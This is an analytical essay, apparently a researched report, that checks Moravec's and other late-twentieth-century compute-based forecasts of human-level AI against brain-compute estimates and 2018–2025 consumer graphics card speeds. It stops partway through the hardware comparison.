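# Late-twentieth-century forecasts of human-level AI from computer power, scored against the AI of the 2020s

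## What did the hardware forecasts of human-level AI say?

Between the mid-1970s and about 2000, a handful of computer scientists and writers tried to predict when human-level artificial intelligence would arrive by comparing computers with brains. They estimated how much computing a human brain does and projected the falling cost of computers forward to find when a machine that powerful would become affordable. They expected machines with human abilities around that date or some years later. The best known is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who began making the argument as a doctoral student at Stanford and continued it at Carnegie Mellon University, chiefly in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Several of the others borrowed his numbers. Moravec's later forecasts put cheap computers as powerful as a human brain in the 2020s.

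### Units

Moravec measured computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a small step such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. The PDP-10, the standard machine of AI laboratories in the 1970s, ran at about 1 MIPS. Moravec's last estimate for the brain was 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. Engineers today usually count arithmetic operations on real numbers, called FLOP, and measure speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An instruction is not the same as a FLOP, but the forecasters worked in factors of ten and mostly treated the two as equivalent.

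"Computing power" can mean running compute, the operations per second that a finished system uses while it works, or training compute, the total number of operations spent producing the system beforehand. The brain estimates all concern running compute. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, pointed out that the speech programs of the time took months or years to train, while each customer's copy came already trained. He expected factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, to do the training, and his dates are for the computers that run the trained system.

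Hardware parity is the point at which a computer performs as many useful operations per second as the estimate for the brain. A supercomputer reaches parity many years before a home computer does, so a date for parity means little without a price. The forecasters therefore relied on price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys.

### The argument

Stripped down, the forecasts share three premises:

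1. The human brain does the equivalent of X operations per second.
2. A machine that does X operations per second will be cheap by year Y.
3. AI ability follows the hardware that AI researchers can get.

Without the last of these, the other two give a date only for the hardware. Moravec held it firmly, writing in a chapter of *Robot* that he put online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) that "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." The chapter also explains his focus on price. From 1960 to 1990 computing per dollar grew enormously, yet the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, because research budgets per machine fell just as fast. AI laboratories had $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. After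 1990 the price of a research machine stopped falling and its power began to climb, passing 100 MIPS in 1997. Programs that read text and recognised speech arrived in the same years.

That history fits the premise but does not test it strongly. Moravec would expect disappointing progress during thirty years of flat computing power, but so would someone who thought the field lacked ideas. The only positive evidence comes from one decade of rising computing power and from computer chess, where large companies had paid for special machines all along.

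The premise has supporters again. In a December 2025 essay, the computer-vision researcher Samuel Albanie traced his own belief in it to Moravec. *The compute theory of everything* (2026), a blog post, excerpts the essay at length. Albanie had spent months designing specialised vision systems and then, in early 2021, saw a simple system trained with far more compute beat them. The blogger replies that enough computing power is necessary but not sufficient.

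### How Moravec's figures changed

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, reviewed thirty years of his own estimates. His recollections sometimes differ from his original texts, and the differences affect any scoring of his forecasts.

By his account, the first estimate, written up in 1974, came from comparing switching operations in the brain and in computer circuits, and was about 10^12 operations per second, a million times the computing power AI researchers then had. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together a million microprocessors in about ten years, for a few billion dollars.

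Two years later, Moravec circulated a more exact estimate in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change state once a millisecond, which gives 40 × 10^12 bits per second. On the same measure, a PDP-10 managed about 8.5 million bits per second, and he rounded the ratio to a million. A million PDP-10s at 1 MIPS each would perform 10^12 instructions per second, which is the figure in the retrospective.

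Moravec's printed forecast was a million-dollar machine in ten years, though he later remembered a price in the billions. In 1976 about $1,000 bought a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. Moravec expected computing costs to fall a hundredfold over the next five years and tenfold over the five after that, which would reduce the price to $1 million by about 1986. The billions he remembered probably reflect the price of buying the computers immediately.

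Moravec (1978) also forecast human-level ability in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a version of the essay for general readers. If the hardware came on time and software kept pace, machines able to think as well as humans would begin to appear in ten years, and fifteen years later they would cost as much as a pocket calculator. This forecast put both the hardware and the ability in the second half of the 1980s, and it failed outright. Moravec had already changed his forecast by the end of the 1970s, when he thought a supercomputer could reach the necessary power in about twenty years if AI attracted the kind of effort that went into the weapons laboratories.

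Moravec redid the estimate for *Mind Children* (1988). He started with the retina, which physiologists understood fairly well, compared it with computer-vision programs that did similar work, and scaled up by neuron count to 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain. As he recalled in 2004, the book predicted that a $10,000 machine would have that much computing power by about 2020 or 2030. The preface to *Robot*, which he posted as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), gives the same price and a term of forty years, which would mean 2028 if counted from the publication of *Mind Children*.

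The sentence in the book differs from what Moravec remembered. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, quotes it in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In it, Moravec predicts that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. A review of the book by Rasmus, in *Mind Children*, also gives 2030 for the $1,000 machine. Neither printed price is $10,000. A fall from $10 million to $1,000 in twenty years is a factor of ten every five years, which would put a $10,000 machine in 2025, inside the range he remembered, but the two printed forecasts are still the ones to score.

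Moravec made his last revision in 1998. Neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, so he now scaled by volume instead of by neuron count, and the estimate rose to 10^14. The price of computing had meanwhile begun to fall faster, which partly offset the increase. In the 1998 paper, he predicted that the hardware would appear in cheap machines in the 2020s and gave $1,000 as the price at which a machine "brain" would make economic sense. In 2004 he recalled the predicted date as "about 2030".

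Between 1976 and 1998, Moravec's date for sufficient hardware moved from 1986 to the 2020s, mostly because he changed his view of who would pay for the computer. Going from a $1 million machine to a $1,000 one adds fifteen years at the tenfold-per-five-years rate he considered normal in 1976. His hundredfold higher estimate of the brain's computing power adds another ten. Starting from the 1976 price of $1,000 per PDP-10, the same rate gives 10^14 operations per second for $1,000 in 2016.

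### The other forecasters

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who also wrote on nanotechnology, doubted that MIPS or megaflops were the right units for a brain and preferred to count operations at synapses, the junctions between neurons. Merkle (1989), *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, gave three estimates. The first multiplied about 10^15 synapses by ten operations a second to get 10^16 operations a second. The second scaled up from the retina to get 10^12 to 10^14, in agreement with Moravec. The third, Merkle's own, was based on energy. Moving a nerve impulse one millimetre takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules, and the brain has perhaps 10 watts for useful work, so all its impulses together can travel at most 2 × 10^15 millimetres a second. If a signal meets roughly one synapse per millimetre, that is also the maximum number of synapse operations a second. He settled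 on a range of 10^13 to 10^16. Merkle expected hardware of that power "soon" and called software a major challenge, but he gave no date for human-level AI.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave a date in his 1993 essay on the "technological singularity" but made no estimate of his own of the brain's computing power. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he based this largely on the steady progress of hardware. He also reported that most participants at a recent workshop had agreed with Moravec that computer hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain.

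The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 1998 paper on how long superintelligence would take, used Moravec's 10^14 as a low estimate and 10^17 as a high one, which assumed that a computer would have to simulate every neuron individually. Even with the high estimate, he expected supercomputers to match the brain's computing power between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether computing power doubled every 12 or 18 months. He argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected a machine costing about $1,000 to reach that speed around 2020. By 2029, he expected computers to routinely pass versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell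 machine from human by conversation.

| Forecast | Brain (operations per second) | Hardware: date and price | Ability predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976–78 | about 10^12 | about 1986–88, $1 million | Machines that think as well as humans begin to appear at the same time, if software keeps pace |
| Moravec, *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10^13 | before 2010, $10 million; by 2030, $1,000 | Human equivalence in about 40 years; robots with human intelligence common within 50 |
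| Merkle, 1989 | 10^13 to 10^16 | "soon", no price | No date |
| Vinge, 1993 | None of his own | Parity 10 to 40 years off, no price | Greater-than-human intelligence, 2005 to 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998–99 | 10^14 | 2020s, $1,000 | Human level by 2040, surpassing humans by 2050 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | 2015 to 2024 for the high figure, in supercomputers | Superhuman AI by about 2033 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | about 2020, about $1,000 | Routine passing of Turing tests by 2029 |

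The brain estimates in the table span a factor of 100,000, but most of the later hardware dates fall within about twenty years of one another because the forecasts assume exponential growth. If computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months, a tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by only three to five years. Kurzweil's brain estimate, 200 times Moravec's, delays it by eight to eleven years. Assuming a $1,000 computer instead of a $10 million one delays it by thirteen to twenty years, so the assumed price is the first thing to check when comparing these forecasts.

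None of this protects the premise that ability follows hardware. An error there has no natural size. It could be two years or fifty.

### McCarthy's objection

The most persistent critic of that premise was Moravec's supervisor, John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford laboratory where Moravec worked and was interested in computer reasoning. According to Moravec, McCarthy thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed more theory, joking that it was short two Newtons and three Einsteins.

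In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy wrote that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision". He also saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the day would be adequate even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. On this view more hardware is neither necessary nor sufficient, but McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

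Moravec had claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and merely ran too slowly. McCarthy called this "simply false" and gave an argument that is hard to rebut. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, to process one million-point picture as fully as the human visual system does. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer model of the machine would need only about nine hours. If speed were the only obstacle, Moravec could leave the computer running overnight and demonstrate a program that understood a single photograph. He could not do this, so speed was not the only obstacle.

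Moravec's best answer is in the 1978 essay, though he did not frame it as a reply. His robot-vision program took several minutes per image, and he often needed tens of images to tell whether a change had helped. Ideas that would have slowed the program by a further factor of 10 or 100 meant runs of days or weeks, so he could not reasonably try them. Slow computers therefore keep researchers from finding the right program. This is a good argument, and much of the later history of AI supports it, but it is different from the argument based on the brain estimate. The number of operations a brain performs per second bears on what a finished program needs to run in real time, but has little bearing on how much experimenting it takes to discover that program.

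In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec eventually conceded that the view that existing hardware was enough could seem plausible for reasoning, but he called it "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second. McCarthy did not dispute the price curves. When he read the manuscript of *Mind Children* for Harvard University Press, he found the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate", according to his notes for the *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986). He complained instead that the book was not frank enough about its wishful thinking.

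Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has generalized McCarthy's side of the dispute. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires given that knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but know almost nothing about the last. Carl Shulman, another researcher on the future of AI, replied in the comments that computing has grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour going into AI has grown by only a few, so a forecaster who has to work from inputs should give computing the most weight. Shulman claims considerably less than Moravec, who held that hardware determines the pace of AI progress.

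### Did Moravec predict strong AI for 2010?

Yudkowsky's essay also started an argument about what Moravec had forecast. The essay is a dialogue in which an imaginary Moravec of 1988 predicts strong AI in "2010 or thereabouts". He reasons that a brain does 10^13 operations per second, that supercomputers will match it by about 2010, and that AI should follow immediately. He adds that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move the date by only about seven years. On this reading, the forecast had failed by 2021.

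Christiano called the reading uncharitable and probably mistaken. He thought it rested on the sentence about the $10 million supercomputer, which gives a date only for the hardware. From the surrounding text, he took Moravec to expect transformative effects from AI sometime between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. The writer Gwern cited the 1998 paper, in which Moravec predicted human-level computing for $1,000 in the 2020s but did not commit to how long it would take to turn that into capable systems. On Gwern's reading of the paper, cheap hardware allows the research to start. Yudkowsky replied that the two texts were written a decade apart, and that Moravec may have pushed his dates back as those years passed.

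That is a fair point about method, so the 1988 book has to be judged on its own words. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, skimmed it and found a forecast of human-equivalent computing power in a personal computer in forty years, and a passage that seems to predict machines surpassing humans in every important way within fifty. The book's opening line is consistent with this. The Kirkus review of the 1988 edition quotes Moravec's belief that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", which means by 2038. A description of the book on the Social Science Research Council's site gives a forecast of human equivalence within forty years, in perception and action as well as reasoning.

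One can still get 2010 from the book by taking the supercomputer date and assuming that ability follows hardware without delay. But Moravec did not think anyone would use a supercomputer that way. He recalled in 2004 that by the mid-1980s even an AI supercomputer had seemed unlikely to him, which is why he turned to the price of small machines. That recollection is weak evidence, but he had already made the same point in the 1998 paper. He expected the supercomputers of about 2008 to be more than powerful enough to match a brain, but thought it unlikely that their owners would waste them on doing what any human can do. So the 2010 reading gets the hardware right but attributes to Moravec an inference that he had explicitly rejected by 1998 and had very likely rejected ten years earlier.

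Moravec forecast dates for humanlike machines as well as for hardware, so his defenders overstate things a little in the other direction. The 1998 preface promises "humanlike competence" in thousand-dollar computers in forty years, or 2038. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) has machines reaching human levels of intelligence by 2040 and surpassing them by 2050. The accompanying magazine article, Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, is more cautious, predicting that computers that execute 100 trillion instructions per second will only "start rivaling human intelligence" by 2050. His schedule of robot generations took up roughly the decade or two between the $1,000 computer and the humanlike machine.

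In 1988 Moravec forecast that a $10 million machine would match the brain's computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 one would by 2030, with human-level robots arriving around 2028 and common by 2038. A decade later he raised his estimate of the computing power required tenfold, and forecast the $1,000 machine for the 2020s and human-level intelligence by about 2040. The hardware dates have passed or soon will, but the dates for intelligence are still ahead, and a system that reached human level in the 2020s would be early by his reckoning.

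## How was the brain's computing power estimated from the retina?

Moravec estimated the human brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS by comparing the retina with computer programs that process images. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, starts processing an image before the rest of the brain receives it. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through several kinds of intermediate neuron to about a million output neurons, called ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve.

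### The 1998 derivation

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, assumed that each ganglion cell covers one small patch of the image and signals a difference in brightness, either between neighbouring points (an edge) or between successive moments (motion). The arithmetic is short:

1. An image has a million points, one per ganglion cell, so the retina makes a million detections per image.
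2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, or 100 million instructions per image.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes 1,000 million instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth about 100 million MIPS.

The 100 instructions came from Moravec's experience with robot vision. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) reports that the computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter expected this part of the estimate to be accurate. Ten images a second is roughly the rate above which people stop seeing separate frames. Moravec knew that a flickering light stays noticeable up to about 50 flashes a second, and using that rate instead would multiply the estimate by five.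 He also cited the chess computer Deep Blue as support for the final figure.

### Neurons or volume?

The fourth step leaves much more room for error. The same chapter gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neuron count would therefore give 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of the published figure.

This is also hard to reconcile with the estimate of 10^13 in *Mind Children*. Moravec remembered scaling up to that figure by neuron count, which would require the brain to have 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Leaving out the light-sensitive cells, which make up most of the retina's total, would give about the right ratio. In recalling the method, he did not give the counts he used.

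The volume ratio is also flawed, because Moravec underestimated the size of the retina. He described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. Carlsmith cites a later estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar of 2,500 square millimetres by 0.16 millimetres, or 0.4 cubic centimetres. Sarpeshkar's area must be too high, because an eyeball 24 millimetres across has a total surface of only about 1,800 square millimetres, but a square centimetre is far too low for a layer that lines most of the inside of the eye. The brain is about 4,000 times as large as Sarpeshkar's retina, and still only several thousand times as large as a somewhat smaller one. Moravec's method then gives less than 10 million MIPS, which is closer to his 1988 figure than to his 1998 one.

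### The 1998 commentary

The journal that published Moravec's paper also printed *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, in which the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned whether hardware sets the pace of AI. He pointed out that Moravec's examples of progress following hardware came from fields such as chess and speech recognition, which many researchers had avoided because they thought computing power was the limit there. Those researchers worked on problems they thought were limited by knowledge, and Moravec's examples provide little evidence about those problems. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but he still thought computing power was the limit under the conditions of the time.

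Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, thought the brain estimates "fairly robust" overall but had several objections to the method. The retina is highly optimised and rather uniform, so it may not represent the rest of the brain. It also has to be flat, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might do considerably more computing.

Sandberg also objected to scaling by volume. He put the brain at 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina's 10^8, and mistakenly concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. Sandberg's ratio is smaller than Moravec's, so it lowers the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's figure ten to a hundred times too large.

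Sandberg's separate estimate for the cortex is a hundred times Moravec's figure. He divided the cortex's 30 billion cells into columns of about 100 neurons, which he took as the basic units of thought, and rounded the number of columns to 10^8. If each column connects to 1 percent of the others, there are 10^14 links. At 100 spikes a second on each link and one instruction per spike, the cortex needs 10^16 instructions a second, or 10^10 MIPS. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Without the rounding, there are 3 × 10^8 columns, and because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, the estimate is nine times higher.

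Moravec agreed that the retina is atypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. He defended using volume by arguing that two small neurons need about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should maximise useful computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. Counting neurons would then be misleading wherever cells differ in size. He also rejected counting spikes, since "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it."

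The evolutionary argument is a reasonable case against counting neurons, but it does not show that the retina and the cortex do the same amount of computation per cubic millimetre. Moravec accepted that they face different constraints, and he had no way to tell whether this made his figure for the brain too high or too low. Evolution may have packed the retina more densely than other tissue, because vision matters so much and the retina has to be thin and transparent, in which case the figure is too high. Or the rest of the brain, which does not have to be transparent, may have evolved better designs, and the figure is too low.

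### Memory

Moravec estimated the brain's memory separately. Most of the evidence suggested that memory is stored in the synapses, each of which can settle into a number of distinguishable states, so he allowed one byte per synapse. For 100 trillion synapses, that gives 10^14 bytes, or 100 million megabytes. Sandberg thought a byte per synapse agreed with experience from neural modelling. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the physical limits of a civilisation's computing, uses 10^15 bytes.

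Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes and its processing power at 100 million MIPS. Computers had also kept to about one megabyte per MIPS throughout their history, and he took the match as agreement between his two estimates. It is weak support for them, because the ratio in computers reflects what customers would pay for, as he explained, and a brain need not share it. The match also depends on which processing estimate is used. With the 10^13 calculations per second of *Mind Children*, it is off by a factor of ten.

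### What later retina models imply

The retina does more than detect edges and motion. It has about 40 types of ganglion cell, according to *The Standard Model of the Retina* (Meister, 2025). Some respond only to movement in one direction. Others fire when an object moves differently from its background, but not when the whole scene shifts, as it does whenever the eye moves. Still others respond near the leading edge of a moving object, which compensates for the slowness of the light-sensitive cells.

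Markus Meister, a neurobiologist, argues that one fairly simple model explains most of this. In simplified form, the signal G from a ganglion cell is

G = Σ wᵢ N(Kᵢ ∗ S)

where S is the pattern of light on the retina. Each filter Kᵢ takes a weighted sum of the light at nearby points over the last fraction of a second. N is a nonlinear step, typically one that passes positive values and blocks negative ones, and the weights wᵢ set how much each filtered signal contributes. Types of ganglion cell differ in the values of K, N and w. Moravec's list of functions was therefore too short, but this alone does not raise his estimate much, because he had already budgeted one detection for every ganglion cell. The open question is whether 100 instructions are enough to work out what one cell will do.

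Neural networks trained to predict ganglion cells' responses to natural scenes use far more computation. The neurobiologist Stephen Baccus explained how much his group's network uses in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020). The network's input is a 50-by-50-pixel patch over 40 time steps of 10 milliseconds each.

| Layer | What it computes | Operations per 10 ms step |
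|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 36 × 36 units, each filtering 15 × 15 pixels over 40 time steps | 187 million |
| 2 | 8 × 26 × 26 units, each filtering 11 × 11 points in 8 channels | 10.5 million |
| 3 | One ganglion cell, combining all 8 × 26 × 26 units | 10,816 |

The total is 197 million operations per step, or about 20 billion FLOP/s for one cell. Additional cells share the first two layers and add operations only to the third, so 2,500 cells would take 22.4 billion FLOP/s, about 9 million each. Carlsmith rounded this to 10^7 and multiplied by a million ganglion cells to get 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole retina, 10,000 times Moravec's estimate. A factor of ten comes from updating 100 times a second instead of ten, and the remaining factor of about a thousand comes from using roughly 90,000 operations per update instead of 100. Carlsmith estimated that a second network, which Batty and colleagues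 fitted to primate cells in 2017, implies about 10^14 FLOP/s.

Both networks predict retinal cells' responses well but imperfectly. Baccus put the correlation between his model's predictions and a cell's responses at 85 to 90 percent of the correlation between the cell's own responses when the same scene was repeated. His group had not yet checked whether the model reproduced correlations between cells, and had done little testing with dim light or sudden changes in brightness. The version Carlsmith used was trained on data from salamander retinas, and *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (2025) still uses salamander recordings from the same source.

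These gaps could push the true figure above 10^13, but there is a stronger case that the networks use more computation than the task needs. Carlsmith saw no evidence that networks of this size were necessary, and Baccus expected a fairly small one to be enough. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2, run ten times a second, uses about 10^10 FLOP/s, half of what Baccus's network needs for one ganglion cell. It sorts colour images with twenty times as many pixels into a thousand categories. The early layers of such classifiers also detect edges, so it would be odd if edge and motion detection in the retina required so much more computation.

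Unlike Moravec's programs, the networks are also designed to reproduce each cell's firing in detail, which on current evidence takes more than a single filtering step. The 2025 review *Retinal processing of natural scenes* finds that two layers often capture responses to still images, but moving natural scenes seem to require at least three.

Carlsmith then scaled the retina estimates up to the whole brain in several ways:

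| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the salamander network's 10^13 | From the primate network's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
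| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

Moravec and Sandberg argued about the scaling, which changes the estimates in this table by a factor of about 1,000, but the choice of retina model changes them by a factor of 100,000.

Two retina specialists, Baccus and Meister, took the extrapolation seriously. Baccus answered "maybe" when Carlsmith asked whether neurons in the cortex need about as much computing as those in the retina, and thought a comparison by volume might work. His main worry was that signals in the retina run mostly one way, while regions of the cortex constantly send feedback to one another, which may make the precise timing of spikes more important. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), Meister was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina as an upper limit. He expected human-level AI to need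 less computing power, because the brain uses huge numbers of noisy neurons to represent a quantity that a silicon chip can store reliably once.

### Imitating a function and simulating neurons

Moravec's estimate works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron in the brain. He thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. The figure was for efficient programs that do the combined work of about a thousand neurons without representing them individually.

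The two approaches can give very different estimates for a computer chip. Carlsmith imagines someone trying to estimate the power of a V100, a graphics processor, from its parts without knowing how it works. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second, so allowing one operation per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s. The estimate is 200,000 times too high because it counts the behaviour of every transistor, while a user cares only about the arithmetic the transistors perform together.

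The computing power needed to simulate the brain depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Carlsmith's figures for computing when each of 10^11 neurons fires start at 10^13 FLOP/s for the simplest artificial neuron. They rise to 10^15 for a simplified spiking model and 10^17 for the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the electrical currents across a neuron's membrane. Simulating every neuron with a neural network trained to copy a detailed model of a single neuron would take about 10^21. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists which biological details a faithful emulation needs as an unresolved question, so nobody can yet say which of these figures is right.

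Moravec's approach avoids that question. Paul Hughes, another commentator in 1998, argued that microtubules, protein structures inside neurons, might also compute, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had started from what the whole retina does, so his comparison already included the contribution of every mechanism inside it, unless the retina produced results that no one yet suspected. This is a good answer to Hughes, but an estimate based on function is too low if it leaves out something the tissue does, and Moravec had left out several things. A simulation can include unknown functions without anyone identifying them, but it also includes a great deal of detail that may be irrelevant.

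### Carlsmith's range and later figures

Carlsmith put most weight on a count of signals between neurons. He assumed the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving a spike 0.1 to 1 times a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, that comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He judged that this range would also cover simple models of learning and of when neurons fire. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and less than 10 percent likely that it would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

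He gave the retina method less weight because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and because it is unclear how much computing power is needed to fully reproduce its function. He treated the high figures from neural-network models as weak evidence that his own range was too low.

These amounts of computing power would probably be enough to match the brain. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares making such estimates to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. That many bricks can make a bridge, but a better design might use far fewer.

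Moravec's estimate of 10^14 falls inside Carlsmith's range, at a tenth of the central estimate. If Carlsmith's central estimate is about right, Moravec's was good enough for dating hardware parity, because a tenfold error moves the date by only a few years. But Moravec's volume ratio was probably more than ten times too large, and his allowance for the retina may have been much too small. These errors push the result in opposite directions, so the two estimates are close partly by luck.

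Recent papers have not settled on a different number. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same figure but raises it to 10^24 FLOP a year, about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, for running AI on the hardest tasks, because the brain is unusually efficient. It allows a factor of 100 either way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10^16 FLOP/s and gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17. Two of the three papers start from Carlsmith's estimate, so their rough agreement is not much of an independent check on it.

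## Did computers reach the forecast power at the forecast price?

Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, at a price of about $1,000. Home computers reached that speed between 2018 and 2022 if one counts the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs use. But MIPS measures ordinary processor instructions, and by that measure they are still more than 100 times too slow in 2026 and will almost certainly miss the deadline.

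Moravec's $1,000 needs adjusting for inflation because he chose it as a price at which a machine would cost less than a human worker, and wages rise along with prices. Adjusted for US consumer prices, $1,000 in 1998 was equivalent to about $1,550 in 2018, $1,950 at the start of 2025, and $2,000 now. That amount also has to buy a whole computer, because Moravec's 2004 retrospective described the target as a $1,000 machine of the personal-computer class.

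### From instructions to arithmetic operations

A fast desktop processor in 2026 has about 16 cores, each running at about 5 billion cycles a second. If each core completes two to four instructions per cycle, the chip executes 160,000 to 320,000 MIPS. Even at eight per cycle, about the most that current designs allow, it would execute only 640,000 MIPS, less than a hundredth of Moravec's target of 100 million. By Moravec's account, personal computers passed 100 MIPS in 1997. If they now execute about 320,000 MIPS, their speed has doubled about every two and a half years, and at that rate home computers will reach his target in the late 2040s.

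But instructions have changed since 1997. An instruction on an early personal computer usually did one thing to one number. A current one can multiply 16 pairs of numbers and add each product to a running total, which makes 32 arithmetic operations. If each operation is counted, the same 16-core processor can do up to about 5 trillion FLOP/s. Because the number of operations per instruction varies, no fixed factor converts MIPS into FLOP/s. Wikipedia's *Millions of instructions per second* also notes that MIPS ratings are hard to compare across processor designs.

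The measure of computer power should suit the work behind Moravec's estimate. His edge and motion detectors repeat one short calculation at every point of an image. Graphics cards are built for this kind of work, with thousands of small processors that apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Turing Architecture Explored* shows how a maker calculates a card's peak speed: 4,352 processors × 1.635 billion cycles a second × 2 = 14.2 trillion FLOP/s. The factor of two counts a multiplication and an addition, which each processor can do in a single step. An ordinary program on a 1990s computer needed separate instructions for the two, so counting both is fair when comparing with MIPS.

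Moravec's own practice supports counting the graphics card. He rated special-purpose circuits by the speed a general-purpose computer would need to do the same job. He therefore credited Deep Blue with 3 million MIPS while it played chess, though its general-purpose processors managed only about 1,000 MIPS. By that convention, a graphics card's arithmetic counts when it runs a neural network, but the same card would get a very low rating for running a spreadsheet.

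### When graphics cards reached the target

A card also does arithmetic faster when it uses fewer bits, or binary digits, for each number. A 32-bit number carries about seven decimal digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 values and a 4-bit number 16. In 2018 the chipmaker NVIDIA also began putting tensor cores, circuits that only multiply and add blocks of numbers, into its mainstream consumer cards. The table gives peak speeds from NVIDIA's specifications for 2018 and 2025, in trillions of operations per second. Moravec's target is 100 trillion.

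| Size of number | RTX 2080 Ti (2018, $999 to $1,199) | RTX 5080 (2025, $999) | RTX 5090 (2025, $1,999) | Target first reached for about $1,000 in 1998 money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 14.2 | 56.3 | 104.8 | 2025, card alone |
| 16 bits | 114 | 225 | 419 | 2018 |
| 8 bits | 228 | 450 | 838 | 2018 |
| 4 bits | 455 | 900 | 1,676 | 2018 |

The forecast only just came true at 32-bit precision. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX "Blackwell" GPUs* gives the RTX 5090's release date as 30 January 2025 and its price as $1,999. That price is about $50 over the adjusted budget and doesn't include the rest of the computer.

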